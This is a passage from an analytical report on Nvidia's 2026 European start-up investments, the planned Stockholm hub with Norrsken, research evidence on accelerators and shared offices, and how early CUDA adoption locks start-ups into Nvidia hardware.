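| Agile Robots | Germany | Robots | October 2026 | None |
| Avelios Medical | Germany | Hospital software | October 2026 | None |
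| Mirelo | Germany | AI-generated sound for video | October 2026 | None |
| Reflex Aerospace | Germany | Satellites | October 2026 | None |

The October companies total 13, one fewer than Huang's 14. The missing company could be Swedish, since Huang also visited Stockholm that week, but the reports of the tour contain no evidence of this.

### How much of the $2 billion can be traced

Almost all the companies have been named, but none of the $2 billion can be traced to a particular company. The German figure does not help to trace it, because it covers a whole year and so includes earlier deals. *trend* lists two other German companies in which Nvidia holds shares, Neura Robotics and Black Forest Labs.

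If $2 billion were divided equally among 14 start-ups, each would receive about $143 million, and the five announced in London would together receive more than $700 million. According to Butcher, those five had previously raised less than $200 million in total. Riverlane accounted for $125 million of that, while Hiverge had announced only $5 million. Such young companies are unlikely to have received several times everything they had ever raised, so either most of the money went to bigger companies such as Doctolib, which investors valued at €5.8 billion in 2022, or the $2 billion includes things other than these stakes.

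Nvidia has not disclosed whether its European promise includes the $250 million of compute for British universities, money promised through venture capital firms, or the Stockholm hub. Butcher writes that the British deals build on the £2 billion pledge of 2025. If so, Nvidia may be counting the same money towards both a British promise and the European one, which would be legitimate as long as nobody adds the two together.

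These amounts are small for Nvidia, which made a net profit of $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, according to Xinhua's report on its results of 17 November 2026, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. At that rate it earns $2 billion in about three days and $10 billion in two weeks. Nvidia can therefore make European investments that have little chance of a good financial return, provided they help it sell chips. An ordinary venture capital firm can't do this because it has to return money to its own investors.

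The choice of companies fits that motive. Foresight's software helps builders finish data centres sooner, and finished data centres need chips. Riverlane has worked with Nvidia on using GPUs to recalibrate the software that corrects errors in quantum computers. Prima Mente trains models of Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease on Isambard, a British public supercomputer with Nvidia chips, according to Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*. In a second article, *Nvidia is love-bombing European startups*, Butcher sees a "steely-eyed vision" behind the generosity. This is a fair reading, although most corporate investors look for start-ups useful to them.

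Four of the 13 companies work on health or drug discovery, and none is mainly a climate company, though Entalpic's materials might prove useful for climate work. The Stockholm hub's climate start-ups therefore have fewer precedents for an investment from Nvidia than its health start-ups do. Nvidia's main climate announcement of the tour was a partnership with Prince William's Earthshot Prize, to which it will contribute compute and technical expertise.

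### Huang's case for building AI in Europe

Huang told his Paris audience that "Europe needs to get in the race." Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States has 75%, according to McHugh. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, president of the investment firm General Catalyst, called compute "the big bottleneck". Her firm invests in AI companies and would benefit from cheaper compute, but buyers and sellers agree that compute is scarce.

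Huang's answer is sovereign AI. In Berlin he presented a ready-made computing centre, delivered in a box like a shipping container, that he said would let countries set up their own data centres in days instead of months. It will help less where the delay comes from waiting for a grid connection.

The 5% figure also overstates the disadvantage for many start-ups. A company in Stockholm can rent GPUs in Virginia, and the distance hardly matters for training a model on public data. Local capacity matters more when the data is sensitive, or when a government fears that a foreign supplier could be ordered to cut off its access.

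Huang also argues that open models suit Europe better than closed ones because they can cost less to run and users can adapt them to different languages and local needs. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that customers send their data to the developer and pay for each answer. IT之家's *黄仁勋又出手了，英伟达拟再砸20亿美元加码欧洲AI* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that his recent investments are meant to spread open models and make the market less dependent on a few technology giants.

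He is right that an open model gives its users more control. A hospital can run one on its own computers, keep patient data on site and use the same version for years. But open models also suit Nvidia, because users who get the model for free have more to spend on the chips to run it. An organisation that runs its own model must also buy or rent GPUs, while some large developers of closed models, notably Google, run them on chips they designed themselves.

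This case leaves out a risk of open models. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can keep a copy and remove its safeguards. If the developer then finds a dangerous ability, it cannot restrict access to the model or withdraw it, as it could with a closed model. This hardly matters for a model that sorts medical images, but it is a good reason for developers to test the most capable general models thoroughly before publishing them, and for governments to require such tests.

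Huang rejected calls to slow AI down, and in Germany he pressed Chancellor Friedrich Merz for lighter rules. "There's nothing to regulate if the industry doesn't thrive," he said, according to Basu. But most of the companies on his list sell planning software, robots or medical tools, and rules aimed at the most powerful general models would barely affect them. So Europe could regulate dangerous models strictly and still build the industry he wants. In Berlin, Huang showed software that confines AI applications and blocks them when they break a company's policy, so he accepts that they need outside limits, and the disagreement is over who should set them.

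### How an investment comes back as sales

Circular investment means that a supplier invests in a customer, which then spends part of the money on the supplier's products. The following example and all its figures are invented.

Nvidia pays $100 million for new shares in a start-up that wants to train a large model. The start-up spends $40 million on salaries and offices and $60 million on renting GPUs from a cloud company. To serve the start-up, the cloud company buys $40 million of new Nvidia hardware and spends the other $20 million on electricity, buildings and staff. The hardware costs Nvidia $10 million to make.

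Nvidia's accounts now show $40 million of extra sales and a gross profit of $30 million. They do not show the $100 million as a cost, because Nvidia lists the shares it received as assets. Nvidia has $70 million less cash, because it paid $100 million for the shares and $10 million to make the hardware, and got $40 million back. Investors who look only at sales see $40 million of new demand from a cloud company and can't easily tell that the money came from Nvidia.

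If the start-up finds paying customers, it can rent its next GPUs with its own income, and Nvidia gains both a customer and a valuable stake. If the start-up fails, its shares become worthless, Nvidia loses $70 million overall, and the cloud company is left with idle GPUs and little reason to order more.

Nvidia's investment creates extra demand for its chips only when the start-up would otherwise have raised less money or bought a rival's chips. If another investor would have paid the same $100 million for the shares, the start-up would have rented the same GPUs anyway, and Nvidia's money would have changed only who owned the shares.

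Data centre companies can spend more on Nvidia hardware than Nvidia invests in them. With $100 million from Nvidia to absorb initial losses, such a company might borrow another $300 million and spend $250 million of the total on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia's sales would then be two and a half times its investment, and lenders would bear most of the risk.

Nvidia owns shares in Mistral and supplies the chips for its data centres. Mistral trained its latest model on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to IT之家. At Sferical One's cost per GPU, 4,000 GPUs would cost about 3.5 billion kronor, or some $350 million. That is large compared with the roughly €400 million that Nvidia and Mistral's other smaller investors put into the 2025 round. The comparison is rough, because Mistral's price for the chips is not public and the company has other sources of money.

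### Inflated demand, a bubble and dependence

Critics worry that nobody can tell how much of the demand for Nvidia's chips would survive without Nvidia's money. Basu reports that investors are examining this circular flow of money, and that the shares and bonds of companies like CoreWeave have plunged. CoreWeave, which Nvidia also backs, is one of the "neoclouds", companies that borrow heavily to buy GPUs and rent them out. If the neoclouds cannot repay their debts, they will stop buying, and idle GPUs will push down rental prices. Start-ups would benefit from the lower prices, but those that depend on AI investors might find nobody willing to fund them.

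There is a precedent from the late 1990s, when makers of telecoms equipment lent their customers money to buy it. When many of those customers failed after 2000, the suppliers lost both the loans and the sales.

Nvidia's European investments are too small to create much false demand on their own. Its revenue in the latest quarter was $115.8 billion, or more than $460 billion a year at that pace. If 40% of the $10 billion came back as purchases, as in the invented example, they would add less than 1% to annual sales. If purchases were two and a half times the investment, as in the data centre example, they would add about 5%, but few of the European companies build data centres. Inflated demand is a more serious worry in Nvidia's much bigger deals with American AI companies and neoclouds. In Europe, the worry applies mainly to Nscale and, to a lesser degree, Mistral.

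Huang responds to talk of a bubble by saying that demand is still accelerating and that governments will pay for much of the next wave because they see AI as a national necessity. Nvidia's sales growth supports the first claim. But that growth includes any purchases made with borrowed money, so it doesn't show whether buyers will earn enough to keep buying. Governments can keep funding projects that private investors would abandon, which makes demand steadier but doesn't make the projects worthwhile.

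Brian Colello, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, takes a calmer view, describing the European deals as part of Nvidia's worldwide practice of reinvesting spare cash in AI. He is explaining the practice more than defending it, but his explanation supports a reasonable defence. Nvidia pays with profits it has already made, so it can lose the whole $10 billion without endangering itself. It mostly buys shares, whereas the telecoms suppliers made loans that their customers had to repay. Outside investors also provide a check on valuations. ASML, which had no chips to sell to Mistral, paid more than three quarters of the €1.7 billion, so Mistral's valuation did not rest on Nvidia's judgement alone.

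This defence addresses the concern about Nvidia's own finances fairly well, but it doesn't address dependence, which is the stronger objection in Europe. Basu concludes that countries seeking independence in AI may end up relying more than ever on one American company. Koopman (2026), in *Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*, reports the same concern about the compute promised to British universities. In Berlin, Nvidia also began offering countries a complete package of its chips and a new family of its open models. Nvidia could soon be a European start-up's shareholder and the supplier of its chips, programming tools and model.

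European start-ups depend on Nvidia mostly because there are few good alternatives to its chips. A small shareholding does not let Nvidia dictate what a start-up buys, and refusing the money would not give Europe its own chipmaker. A start-up can still limit its dependence at little expense early on by occasionally testing its software on a rival's chips and refusing any investment that obliges it to buy from the investor. Governments have more bargaining power than any start-up and could require publicly funded computing centres to support more than one maker's chips. Sweden is instead reducing the variety of chips in its public computing centres, as NAISS retires Dardel, which uses AMD chips.

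## The Stockholm hub announced on 15 October 2026

Roselyne Min reported the news of the hub for Euronews on the afternoon of Huang's visit. Min wrote in the future tense, so the hub had probably not opened by then.

In its headline and summary, Euronews reported only a plan to bring together selected Swedish start-ups, Nvidia staff and a biotechnology demonstration lab. The summary doesn't include the hub's address, opening date, size or budget, or the names of the start-ups. Neither Nvidia nor Norrsken seems to have made its own announcement. Norrsken's other activities and the AI Gothenburg hub that Nvidia already supports give some idea of what the missing details are likely to be.

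The hub does not seem to have been a main part of the visit. Six days earlier, Dagens PS's *AI-jätten Nvidias vd till Sverige* (2026) listed two engagements for Huang. In the afternoon he would appear with Marcus Wallenberg and Jenny Nordlöw on the island of Skeppsholmen, where they launched Sferical One. In the evening he would open an "Nvidia Ecosystem Reception" for Nordic leaders at Münchenbryggeriet, a former brewery. Euronews had published its article by 4.38 pm, so the hub was probably announced before the reception, though that would have been a natural place to present a hub for start-ups.

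### Who runs it, and where

Euronews gave the article two headlines that differ on who is in charge. Nvidia is "to open" the hub in one, but it "joins" the foundation to launch it in the other, which suggests that Norrsken started the project.

The second version is more plausible. Norrsken has run shared offices since 2017, while Nvidia has little reason to become a landlord. Nvidia also played a supporting role in Gothenburg. According to Cision's *Sweden accelerates AI for entrepreneurs with NVIDIA as partner*, a press release for AI Gothenburg, a group of private entrepreneurs started that hub and works with the city's business agency, the export promoter Business Sweden and local industry. Nvidia is a "technology partner", as are the Swedish firms Aixia and Qamcom. If the Stockholm hub follows this pattern, Norrsken will run the building and set most of the terms, and Nvidia will contribute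 people and tools.

But Nvidia's role looks bigger in Stockholm in one respect, the presence of its staff. Euronews presents this as a central feature of the hub, whereas Invest in Gothenburg writes mostly about founders learning from one another and meeting investors, partners and customers. Sending employees to work at a hub every week is a larger commitment than lending a name and negotiating discounts.

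The obvious location for the hub is Norrsken's existing house on Birger Jarlsgatan in central Stockholm. It already has tenants, meeting rooms and staff, and Norrsken could set aside a floor within months. It could also hold a simple lab with a few instruments and screens, which would fit almost anywhere. The main argument against the house is that a lab handling living cells or chemicals needs its own ventilation, waste handling and controlled entry, which are expensive to add to a converted tram depot full of desks. If Norrsken and Nvidia want that kind of lab, they may prefer Hagastaden, the district beside the Karolinska hospital where many life science companies already rent space.

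It is also unclear who selects the start-ups. Who does so could matter a great deal, because the two partners would probably look for different companies. Norrsken looks for a social or environmental benefit, so it would have good reason to admit a firm that makes better heat pumps and uses hardly any AI. Nvidia gains most from firms that will need many GPUs, such as one training a large model of human cells. Some companies satisfy both partners, but they are a small part of Sweden's health and climate start-ups.

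"Swedish" may be a requirement for companies joining the Stockholm hub or just a description. AI Gothenburg also serves as a first base for foreign AI teams that want to expand in the city. A Stockholm hub limited to Swedish companies would have fewer applicants, although a foreign founder can register a company in Sweden fairly easily.

### What start-ups may get

Euronews mentions no benefits beyond a place in the building and proximity to Nvidia's staff. It is unclear how much rent companies will pay, though those working on health and climate would presumably qualify for the half-price rent that Norrsken has given impact start-ups. Desks could be free if Nvidia or another sponsor covers the cost.

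How useful the Nvidia staff are will depend on their jobs and on how many of them there are. Nvidia employs engineers who help customers make their models run faster, but also salespeople and managers who look after relations with developers. An engineer can find out from a start-up's code why an expensive GPU sits idle half the time, while a relationship manager can mostly just pass the question on. One engineer shared equally among 20 companies could give each about two hours a week, which is modest but far more than an ordinary member of Inception can expect.

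Compute at the hub would add something only if it went beyond what start-ups can already get. Without the hub, they can join Inception for cloud credits and apply to the Sweden AI Factory for free time on public supercomputers. A local server would add to this. One with eight GPUs, kept busy all year, would provide about 70,000 GPU-hours, worth about €210,000 at an illustrative €3 per hour. Shared among ten companies, that would be enough for each to adapt and test models of moderate size.

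There is no sign that tenants will be able to use Sferical One. According to Dagens PS, Nordlöw told the news agency TT that data on it does not leave Sweden. That would suit start-ups with patient records, which would otherwise have to find a cloud provider with similar guarantees.

The free or cheap help should at least be easy to combine with public support. The EU's ceiling on small amounts of state aid applies only to help from public funds, so a discount that Norrsken or Nvidia funds privately would not count towards it. A company could therefore take a subsidised desk and still use its full allowance on computing time from the AI Factory. This would change if a public agency paid for part of the hub.

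### Money and shares

Euronews's summary does not mention any investment in the start-ups or any requirement that they give up shares for a place. Norrsken does have money for companies at this stage. It has renamed its accelerator Norrsken Evolve, and Silicon Canals reports that it has raised a €57 million fund for pre-seed investments, usually a company's first money from professional investors. The fund's backers include Saminvest, the European Investment Fund and Skaala, the investment firm of the Estonian entrepreneurs Taavet Hinrikus and Sten Tamkivi.

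Evolve aims to invest in 20 to 30 companies a year, according to BeBeez. If it backed 25 a year for four years, it would have at most €570,000 for each, before deducting its own costs and money reserved for second investments. That could pay a team of five for about a year. Its fields, which include biotechnology, renewable energy and health technology, overlap heavily with the hub's.

Evolve would therefore be an obvious investor in the hub's tenants, but neither Silicon Canals nor BeBeez reports a link between Evolve and the hub. The two could be related in at least three ways. The hub could be open to companies that have never dealt with Evolve, as a normal shared office would be. It could admit mainly companies that Evolve has already backed, whose founders would already have given up shares. Or it could offer a place and an investment together, which would make it closer to an accelerator.

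The first arrangement is the best for most founders, because they can use the premises and still choose their investors. AI Gothenburg, which takes no equity, works this way. The third arrangement could suit a team with no money, but founders should then compare the price of the shares with what another investor would pay. They should treat the desk and the advice as a small extra, because half a million euros matters much more to a company of five people than cheap rent does.

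### The demonstration lab, and what researchers can expect

"Demonstration lab" can mean different things. The simplest kind is a showroom, where visitors from hospitals, drug companies or government watch a robot handle samples while a model chooses the next experiment. That can help a start-up sell its product, since buyers tend to trust what they have seen working. A more ambitious lab would let companies test whether a method works on their own samples. A young biotech company would benefit most from a working lab that it can book by the day or rent by the bench, but people don't usually call that a demonstration lab.

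The wording therefore suggests a place for showing and trying things out. Such a place would suit Nvidia, which sells software for biology as well as chips. Its BioNeMo tools help developers train and run models that predict the shapes of proteins or propose new drug molecules. A lab that makes and tests a few of those molecules in front of visitors would advertise these tools well. It could also be useful to the tenants, especially if Nvidia's staff built the demonstrations with them.

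Euronews mentions no university partner, and no fellowships, computing time or lab access for university researchers. Karolinska Institutet, the medical university, and KTH, the technical university, would be the natural partners in Stockholm, but this is a guess based on their location.

Most academic biologists in the city would lose little if the hub stayed closed to them. They can already use SciLifeLab, a national centre for molecular biology with a large site in Solna, just north of central Stockholm. Its specialist staff run advanced instruments for researchers from all over Sweden, and a demonstration lab is unlikely to match it. The hub may appeal more to researchers who want to start a company and need to meet founders, investors and engineers. They would probably enter as founders, under the terms for start-ups.

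### The work of a typical health and climate start-up

Health and climate are grouped together mainly because both are on Norrsken's list of causes. In its appeal to founders, Norrsken also makes a commercial argument: "The biggest rewards come from fixing the biggest problems." This is true only when somebody pays for the solution. A company that cuts a factory's energy bill can charge the factory, but one that gives poor coastal towns better flood warnings may do more good and earn much less, because the people it helps have little money. An investor who wants both profit and impact will tend to choose the first company, but a hub with charitable money behind it could support the second.

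Some companies work on both causes at once. The following company is invented, and so are its figures.

Six people want to design enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, for drug factories. Many drugs are made in steps that need heat, high pressure, metal catalysts and large amounts of solvent. A suitable enzyme can sometimes do the same job in milder conditions. Merck and the enzyme company Codexis did this for the diabetes drug sitagliptin, and reported in 2010 that the new process produced 19% less waste. Such enzymes can benefit health by making drugs cheaper, and the climate by reducing the energy and solvent that factories use.

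The team starts with a natural enzyme that performs a similar reaction badly. An AI model generates a million variants and scores each one for stability and for how well it should hold the drug molecule. At ten seconds per variant on one GPU, this takes about 2,800 GPU-hours, or a week on 16 rented GPUs, and costs about €8,300 at €3 per GPU-hour.

The model's scores are only predictions, so the team tests the 96 highest-scoring variants, the number that fits on a standard lab plate. It orders DNA for each variant, puts the DNA into bacteria, which make the enzymes, and measures how well the enzymes work. This takes four weeks and costs €14,400, or €150 per variant. Most of the variants perform worse than hoped, but the team uses the measurements to improve the model, then repeats the process four more times.

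Five rounds take 25 weeks and cost about €113,000, excluding salaries. If an Nvidia engineer helped the team make its model run twice as fast, the team would save around €21,000 and two and a half weeks. If a lab in the same building cut each round of testing from four weeks to two, because the team no longer had to wait for an outside laboratory, the team would save ten weeks and the salaries for them, about seven and a half weeks more than with the engineer's help. The lab would be worth more than the faster model if the team could use it for its own experiments, but less if it were only a showroom.

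A working lab would also bring duties that an office does not have. In Sweden a company that works with genetically modified bacteria must notify the Work Environment Authority, and riskier work needs a permit. The models need some care too, because a tool that designs useful proteins could also help someone design a toxin. Many DNA suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences, and because the hub selects its tenants, it is well placed to require them to buy only from suppliers that do. This would put almost no burden on honest companies.

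A start-up that works only on climate would get less from a biotechnology lab. A company that predicts wind farm output, for example, needs weather data, GPUs and a power company willing to try its forecasts. The hub's value to such a tenant would come from Nvidia's staff, who may know Nvidia's weather models, and from the other founders.

### Whether the hub belongs to the $2 billion

News of the hub came two days after Huang promised $2 billion of new European investments on 13 October, but no source appears to count the hub in that sum. Euronews gives no amount for the hub in its headline or summary, and the companies named as recipients during Huang's tour are French, British and German.

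The hub would hardly affect the total anyway. If it rents 1,000 square metres at 8,000 kronor per square metre a year, and Nvidia places ten people there at 1.5 million kronor each, rent and staff would come to 23 million kronor a year, or about $2.3 million. Even if Nvidia paid for all of it, that would be a little over 0.1% of the $2 billion. A well-equipped lab could add several million dollars, but the share would still be tiny.

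Equity is a better test, because most of the investments Huang named on the tour are stakes in companies. Nvidia can support a hub without owning any part of its tenants, as it does in Gothenburg, so a place in the Stockholm hub does not promise a founder investment from Nvidia. If Nvidia later bought shares in a tenant, that would be a separate deal, and it might well count towards a European total.

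The hub has more in common with the other help Nvidia offered on the tour, such as computing time for British universities and expertise for the Sweden AI Factory's accelerator. In each case Nvidia provides resources it already has, and the recipients learn to work with its products. The Swedish accelerator also covers life science, so it and the hub may serve some of the same companies. For now, the hub's only demonstrable link with the $2 billion is the timing of Huang's tour.

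### From October to December 2026

No report of the hub opening, a call for applications or a first group of start-ups seems to have appeared by 5 December 2026. On 3 November DIGITIMES published Nvidia's account of the Skeppsholmen event, where Spotify's founder, Daniel Ek, and people from Swedish start-ups joined the industrial companies. The account does not mention the hub, but it is about Sferical One, so the omission is only weak evidence that Nvidia gives the hub a low priority.

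Seven weeks without news is not unusual for a project that needs premises, staff and tenants. The founders of AI Gothenburg also announced their hub before it opened, according to Nordic Life Science's *New AI hub launched in Gothenburg*, but they gave a planned opening year and named industries they hoped to work with, including energy, life science and manufacturing. Start-ups in Stockholm have less to plan around, and would be unwise to delay an office lease or an application for computing time in the hope of a place at the hub.

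Euronews's headline and summary leave the following points open, and neither partner seems to have published the answers:

- the hub's name, address, size and opening date
- who runs it, and who pays for the premises and the lab
- whether there are other partners, such as a university or a hospital
- how start-ups apply, who selects them, and which ones already have a place
- how many Nvidia employees will work there, and in what jobs
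- whether tenants get compute, software or money, and what they pay or give up in shares
- what the lab contains, and whether tenants or outside researchers can run their own experiments in it
- whether Nvidia counts any of its spending on the hub towards the $2 billion

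## What start-ups and suppliers gain from sharing premises

Research on shared offices and accelerators suggests that the Stockholm hub could help its tenants, mainly if they also get regular advice. Start-ups learn from their neighbours only when they are very close by. Free space and money have shown no clear effect on their own, while advice has sometimes had a large one. There seems to be no study of a hub where a chipmaker's engineers work among the tenants, so any estimate of what the supplier gains rests mostly on reasoning about its costs.

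### How far knowledge travels in a building

The most relevant evidence comes from *Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023), which followed 251 start-ups that rented offices in a five-storey building in the United States between August 2014 and January 2017. Managers offered each vacant room to a company on a waiting list, so start-ups did not choose their neighbours. If they had, similar companies might have sat together and used similar tools without speaking to each other.

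The researchers measured learning using records of the software behind each start-up's website, such as tools for tracking errors or visitors. They looked for cases where a company began using a product that another company on its floor already used. This was 2.5 percentage points more likely when the two were within 20 metres' walk of each other. Beyond 20 metres, companies on the same floor influenced each other no more than companies on different floors. The range extended to about 30 metres when the route between two companies passed through a kitchen or other common area.

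The effect is small. If a start-up has ten neighbours that close, the 2.5-point increase means an average of 0.25 more neighbours copying something from it. But the data cover only website software, and founders may have learned much else from one another, such as which investors to avoid.

The distance over which the effect holds probably applies to Stockholm better than the effect's size does, because that distance depends on how people move around an office. A square floor of 1,000 square metres is about 32 metres on each side, so tenants in opposite corners would be out of range. Roche and colleagues did not study suppliers' engineers, but if the findings also apply to them, Nvidia's staff should sit among the start-ups or beside the kitchen rather than in a room of their own.

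Closeness mattered most between companies that were unlike each other, which is encouraging for a hub that mixes health and climate companies. It made no difference in software categories with few products. There are few serious ways to program a GPU, so neighbours probably won't affect a tenant's choice between CUDA and a rival. They are more likely to influence smaller choices, like which database or cloud provider to use.

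Sharing a building did not make most of these companies successful. About 35% closed or left each year, and only eight over the whole period moved out because they had outgrown their offices. Companies did best at raising money when their neighbours were moderately varied and they went to the building's weekly lunch. But founders chose whether to attend, and those who enjoy meeting strangers may also be better at persuading investors.

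### Telling a good hub from good applicants

The same difficulty, which economists call the selection problem, affects almost every success story about a hub. Suppose a hub admits 20 of 100 applicants. Three years later, 10 of the 20 have raised money, compared with 8 of the 80 it turned down. The hub can truthfully advertise that its tenants were five times as likely to raise money. But if its judges are good at spotting strong companies, the same 10 might have raised the money without the hub.

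Admitting companies by lottery would solve this problem, but few hubs want to do that. The next best method is to compare companies just above and just below the admission line. If a hub has 20 places, the companies ranked 20th and 21st are about equally promising, but only the 20th gets in. If companies just above the line later do clearly better than those just below it, the place in the hub is the likely cause.

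In *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017) applied this method to Start-Up Chile, a government programme that gives selected start-ups about $40,000 and shared office space in Santiago for six months, without taking shares. The study covers 3,258 applicants in seven rounds. Three to five judges scored each application, and the 100 highest-ranked companies in a round normally qualified.

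Some companies above the line declined a place, and officials sometimes preferred a company below it, so crossing the line raised the chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points. The method corrects for this by dividing the jump in results at the line by the jump in participation. For example, if companies just above the line raised money 2 percentage points more often than those just below it, the estimated effect of a place would be 2 divided by 0.16, or 12.5 points. The division also magnifies chance differences, so the method needs many applicants.

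Participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to raise money afterwards than rejected applicants, after adjusting for differences such as earlier fundraising. Among companies close to the cutoff for admission, however, some estimates of the effect were positive and others negative, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The judges' choice of companies may therefore explain much of the overall difference. The programme may also have helped strong companies grow and weak ones close sooner, so that the two effects cancelled out.

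A cheap desk in Stockholm is therefore unlikely to determine whether a tenant's company succeeds. The Chilean start-ups also received $40,000, which nobody has promised in Stockholm.

### What regular advice adds

Start-Up Chile also ran a small school for about a fifth of its participants. These participants had monthly half-hour meetings with staff, other founders and industry experts, set goals and had to account for their progress. They also represented the programme at public events and met its prominent guests, such as Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

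Founders competed for these places by presenting their companies to judges. A score of 3.6 or more raised the chance of admission by about 52 percentage points, so Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee compared companies on either side of that score. Together, the school, money and office space raised the chance of securing further funding by 21 percentage points. They also tripled the average amount raised, from $37,000 to $112,000, and doubled average staff from 0.9 to 1.8 people, but had no clear effect on whether companies survived.

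These numbers are less certain than they appear, because only 59 companies attended the school and two of the six main results lose statistical significance if one influential company is left out. The programme also publicised which companies it had chosen, so investors may have responded to a company's selection more than to anything its founders learned. Leatherbee sat on the programme's advisory board during the research.

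Still, the school is a useful model for Stockholm. Even an Nvidia engineer shared among 20 companies could give each far more time than the Chilean founders got in their monthly meetings. But the engineer would mostly discuss models and chips, while the school dealt with strategy, contacts and keeping to a plan. Norrsken's staff or outside mentors would have to help with those.

Accelerators offer the same kind of advice in a more concentrated form. For *Do Accelerators Work?*, Hallen, Cohen and Bingham (2019) obtained confidential lists of applicants from three leading American accelerators. They compared 45 start-ups admitted to four groups in 2011 and 2012 with 217 that were nearly admitted. The accelerators had not ranked these companies, so there was no exact cutoff, and the researchers gave most weight to admitted and rejected companies that resembled each other. One director said he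 and his partners had argued over their choice for seven and a half hours, which suggests that many decisions were close.

| Group | Still running or acquired | 11 or more employees | Money raised | Website traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator B, 2012 | +26.1 points | +75.4 points | +171% | +917% |
| Accelerator E, 2012 | +31.5 points | +30.5 points | +47% | +705% |
| Accelerator X, 2012 | +34.5 points | No clear effect | +47% | +88% |
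| Accelerator E, 2011 | +20.8 points | No clear effect | No clear effect | −33% |

The two groups at Accelerator E had very different results only a year apart, so even a good accelerator's name does not reliably predict its start-ups' results. Hallen and colleagues concluded from more than 70 interviews that founders benefited from consulting many mentors, customers and other founders in a short time. Founders who had started a company before gained more in later fundraising than beginners did. Strategic Management Explorer, which summarises management research, describes a study of 6,723 start-ups at 281 accelerators in which knowledgeable and experienced founders also gained most.

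The percentages in the table are weak evidence about Stockholm because these accelerators were independent of any corporation, worked mainly with internet companies and usually lasted three months. A biotech company may need years to reach its first customer. The hub could still copy the intensive consultation by scheduling many meetings for new tenants in their first few months.

Newer research on accelerators in general is less favourable. In *Beyond Demo Day*, Baek and Hegde (2026) found that most of the 329 American accelerators they studied left companies worse off than if they had joined none, while a few produced large gains. They used data on about 750,000 start-ups and adapted a method that measures how much teachers improve pupils' results, allowing for differences between the pupils at the start. The method can miss differences that the data don't record, although Baek and Hegde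 also checked it against one accelerator's own applicant records. Hegde himself founded Endless Frontier Labs, a programme for science and technology start-ups, according to NYU Stern's *Most Startup Accelerators Destroy Value*.

An accelerator can harm founders because it uses their time and often takes a stake in their companies, typically 6 to 8% when Hallen and colleagues did their study. A hub that takes no shares and lets founders skip its events has less scope to harm them.

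Survival is a poor measure of success, because founders who learn early that an idea won't work can move on to a better one. Yu found in *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?* that accelerator companies closed earlier and more often than others, and that those that closed had raised less money.

Start-up employees may benefit too. In *Managerial Springboards*, González-Uribe, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) found that people who had worked at accelerator start-ups were later more likely to become managers and earned higher wages, even when the start-up had failed. Some of the evidence comes from a single accelerator in Colombia, so the size of the gain may differ in Sweden. But even if the Stockholm hub lost most of its tenants, the city's health and climate companies could still end up with more capable staff.

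### AI Gothenburg so far

AI Gothenburg, which Nvidia already supports as a technology partner, is the closest Swedish comparison. It opened in 2026. Invest in Gothenburg's *Companies flock to new AI Gothenburg* reports that more than 100 companies had applied and about 20 had won a place. The hub expected at least 30 on site by the autumn. Its premises cover 1,200 square metres and have room for 150 people. Its partners include Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg.

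These figures show that founders want a place at the hub, which is unsurprising because they get cheaper computing power and give up no shares. The figures don't measure whether a place helps, and the hub does not seem to have published any results for its tenants' sales, staff or funding. Because the hub chooses its tenants, it will be hard to tell how much it contributed to any later success. One tenant, Staer, develops software for fleets of robots. Its founders include Jan Erik Solem, a co-founder of the mapping company Mapillary, and computer vision experts who had worked at Apple and Meta. Such a team could probably have found investors without the hub.

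Invest in Gothenburg describes eight tenants, of which two work on batteries or vehicle charging and none works on health. Founders in Stockholm can therefore learn something from Gothenburg about how an Nvidia-backed hub runs, but little about whether one suits biotechnology.

AI Gothenburg's team had met about 60 of the applicants. If it keeps a list of the companies it almost admitted, researchers could repeat Hallen and colleagues' comparison in a few years. But with only 20 companies admitted and 40 turned down, they could detect only a large effect. If about 30% of the rejected companies raised money, the share among admitted companies would have to differ by around 25 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The Stockholm hub could keep the same records, and researchers could combine the two sets. It could also fill its last few places by lottery, which would be fairer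 to companies the judges can't rank and would give researchers a cleaner test.

### How early help makes it harder to leave Nvidia

In AI Gothenburg's launch statement, published by Invest in Gothenburg, Linda Malm, who manages Nvidia's Nordic enterprise business, said that start-ups need a community as well as compute and tools. Nvidia also benefits if that community learns to work with its products. Roche and colleagues describe a start-up's early choice of web technology as path-dependent, meaning that it shapes and narrows later choices. An early choice of software for GPUs has the same effect.

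The hypothetical enzyme company from the previous section writes its model in PyTorch, which runs on several makers' chips. An Nvidia engineer finds the slowest part and replaces it with a function written in CUDA. The model now runs twice as fast on Nvidia's GPUs, but the new function doesn't run on other makers' chips. The team then writes other code that relies on the function, adopts an Nvidia library that works well with it, and hires a programmer who knows CUDA. Each step is sensible, but if a rival's chips become cheaper two years later, the company has to replace the function and the library, tune the new code, and check that the model still gives the right answers before it can switch.

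For a health company, checking the rewritten software can cost more than rewriting it. Different chips may add long lists of numbers in a different order, and rounding then makes the results differ slightly. The differences are usually harmless, but a company whose software helps doctors diagnose patients has to show this, and may need a regulator's approval for the change.

In a hypothetical example, a company spends €40,000 a year on computing, and a rival's chips would save it 25%, or €10,000 a year. Switching would have cost €5,000 before the engineer's help and costs €60,000 two years later. The early switch would have paid for itself in six months, but the later one would take six years, so the company stays with Nvidia. If its product succeeds and its computing bill reaches €1 million a year, the saving rises to €250,000 and the same switch pays for itself in about three months. A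 bigger company would also have more code to convert, but it could still leave more easily than a small one.

### The alternatives to CUDA in 2026

The most direct alternative is ROCm, AMD's software layer for its own GPUs. It includes HIP, a way of writing GPU functions so similar to CUDA that AMD's tools can convert much CUDA code automatically. PyTorch also runs on ROCm.

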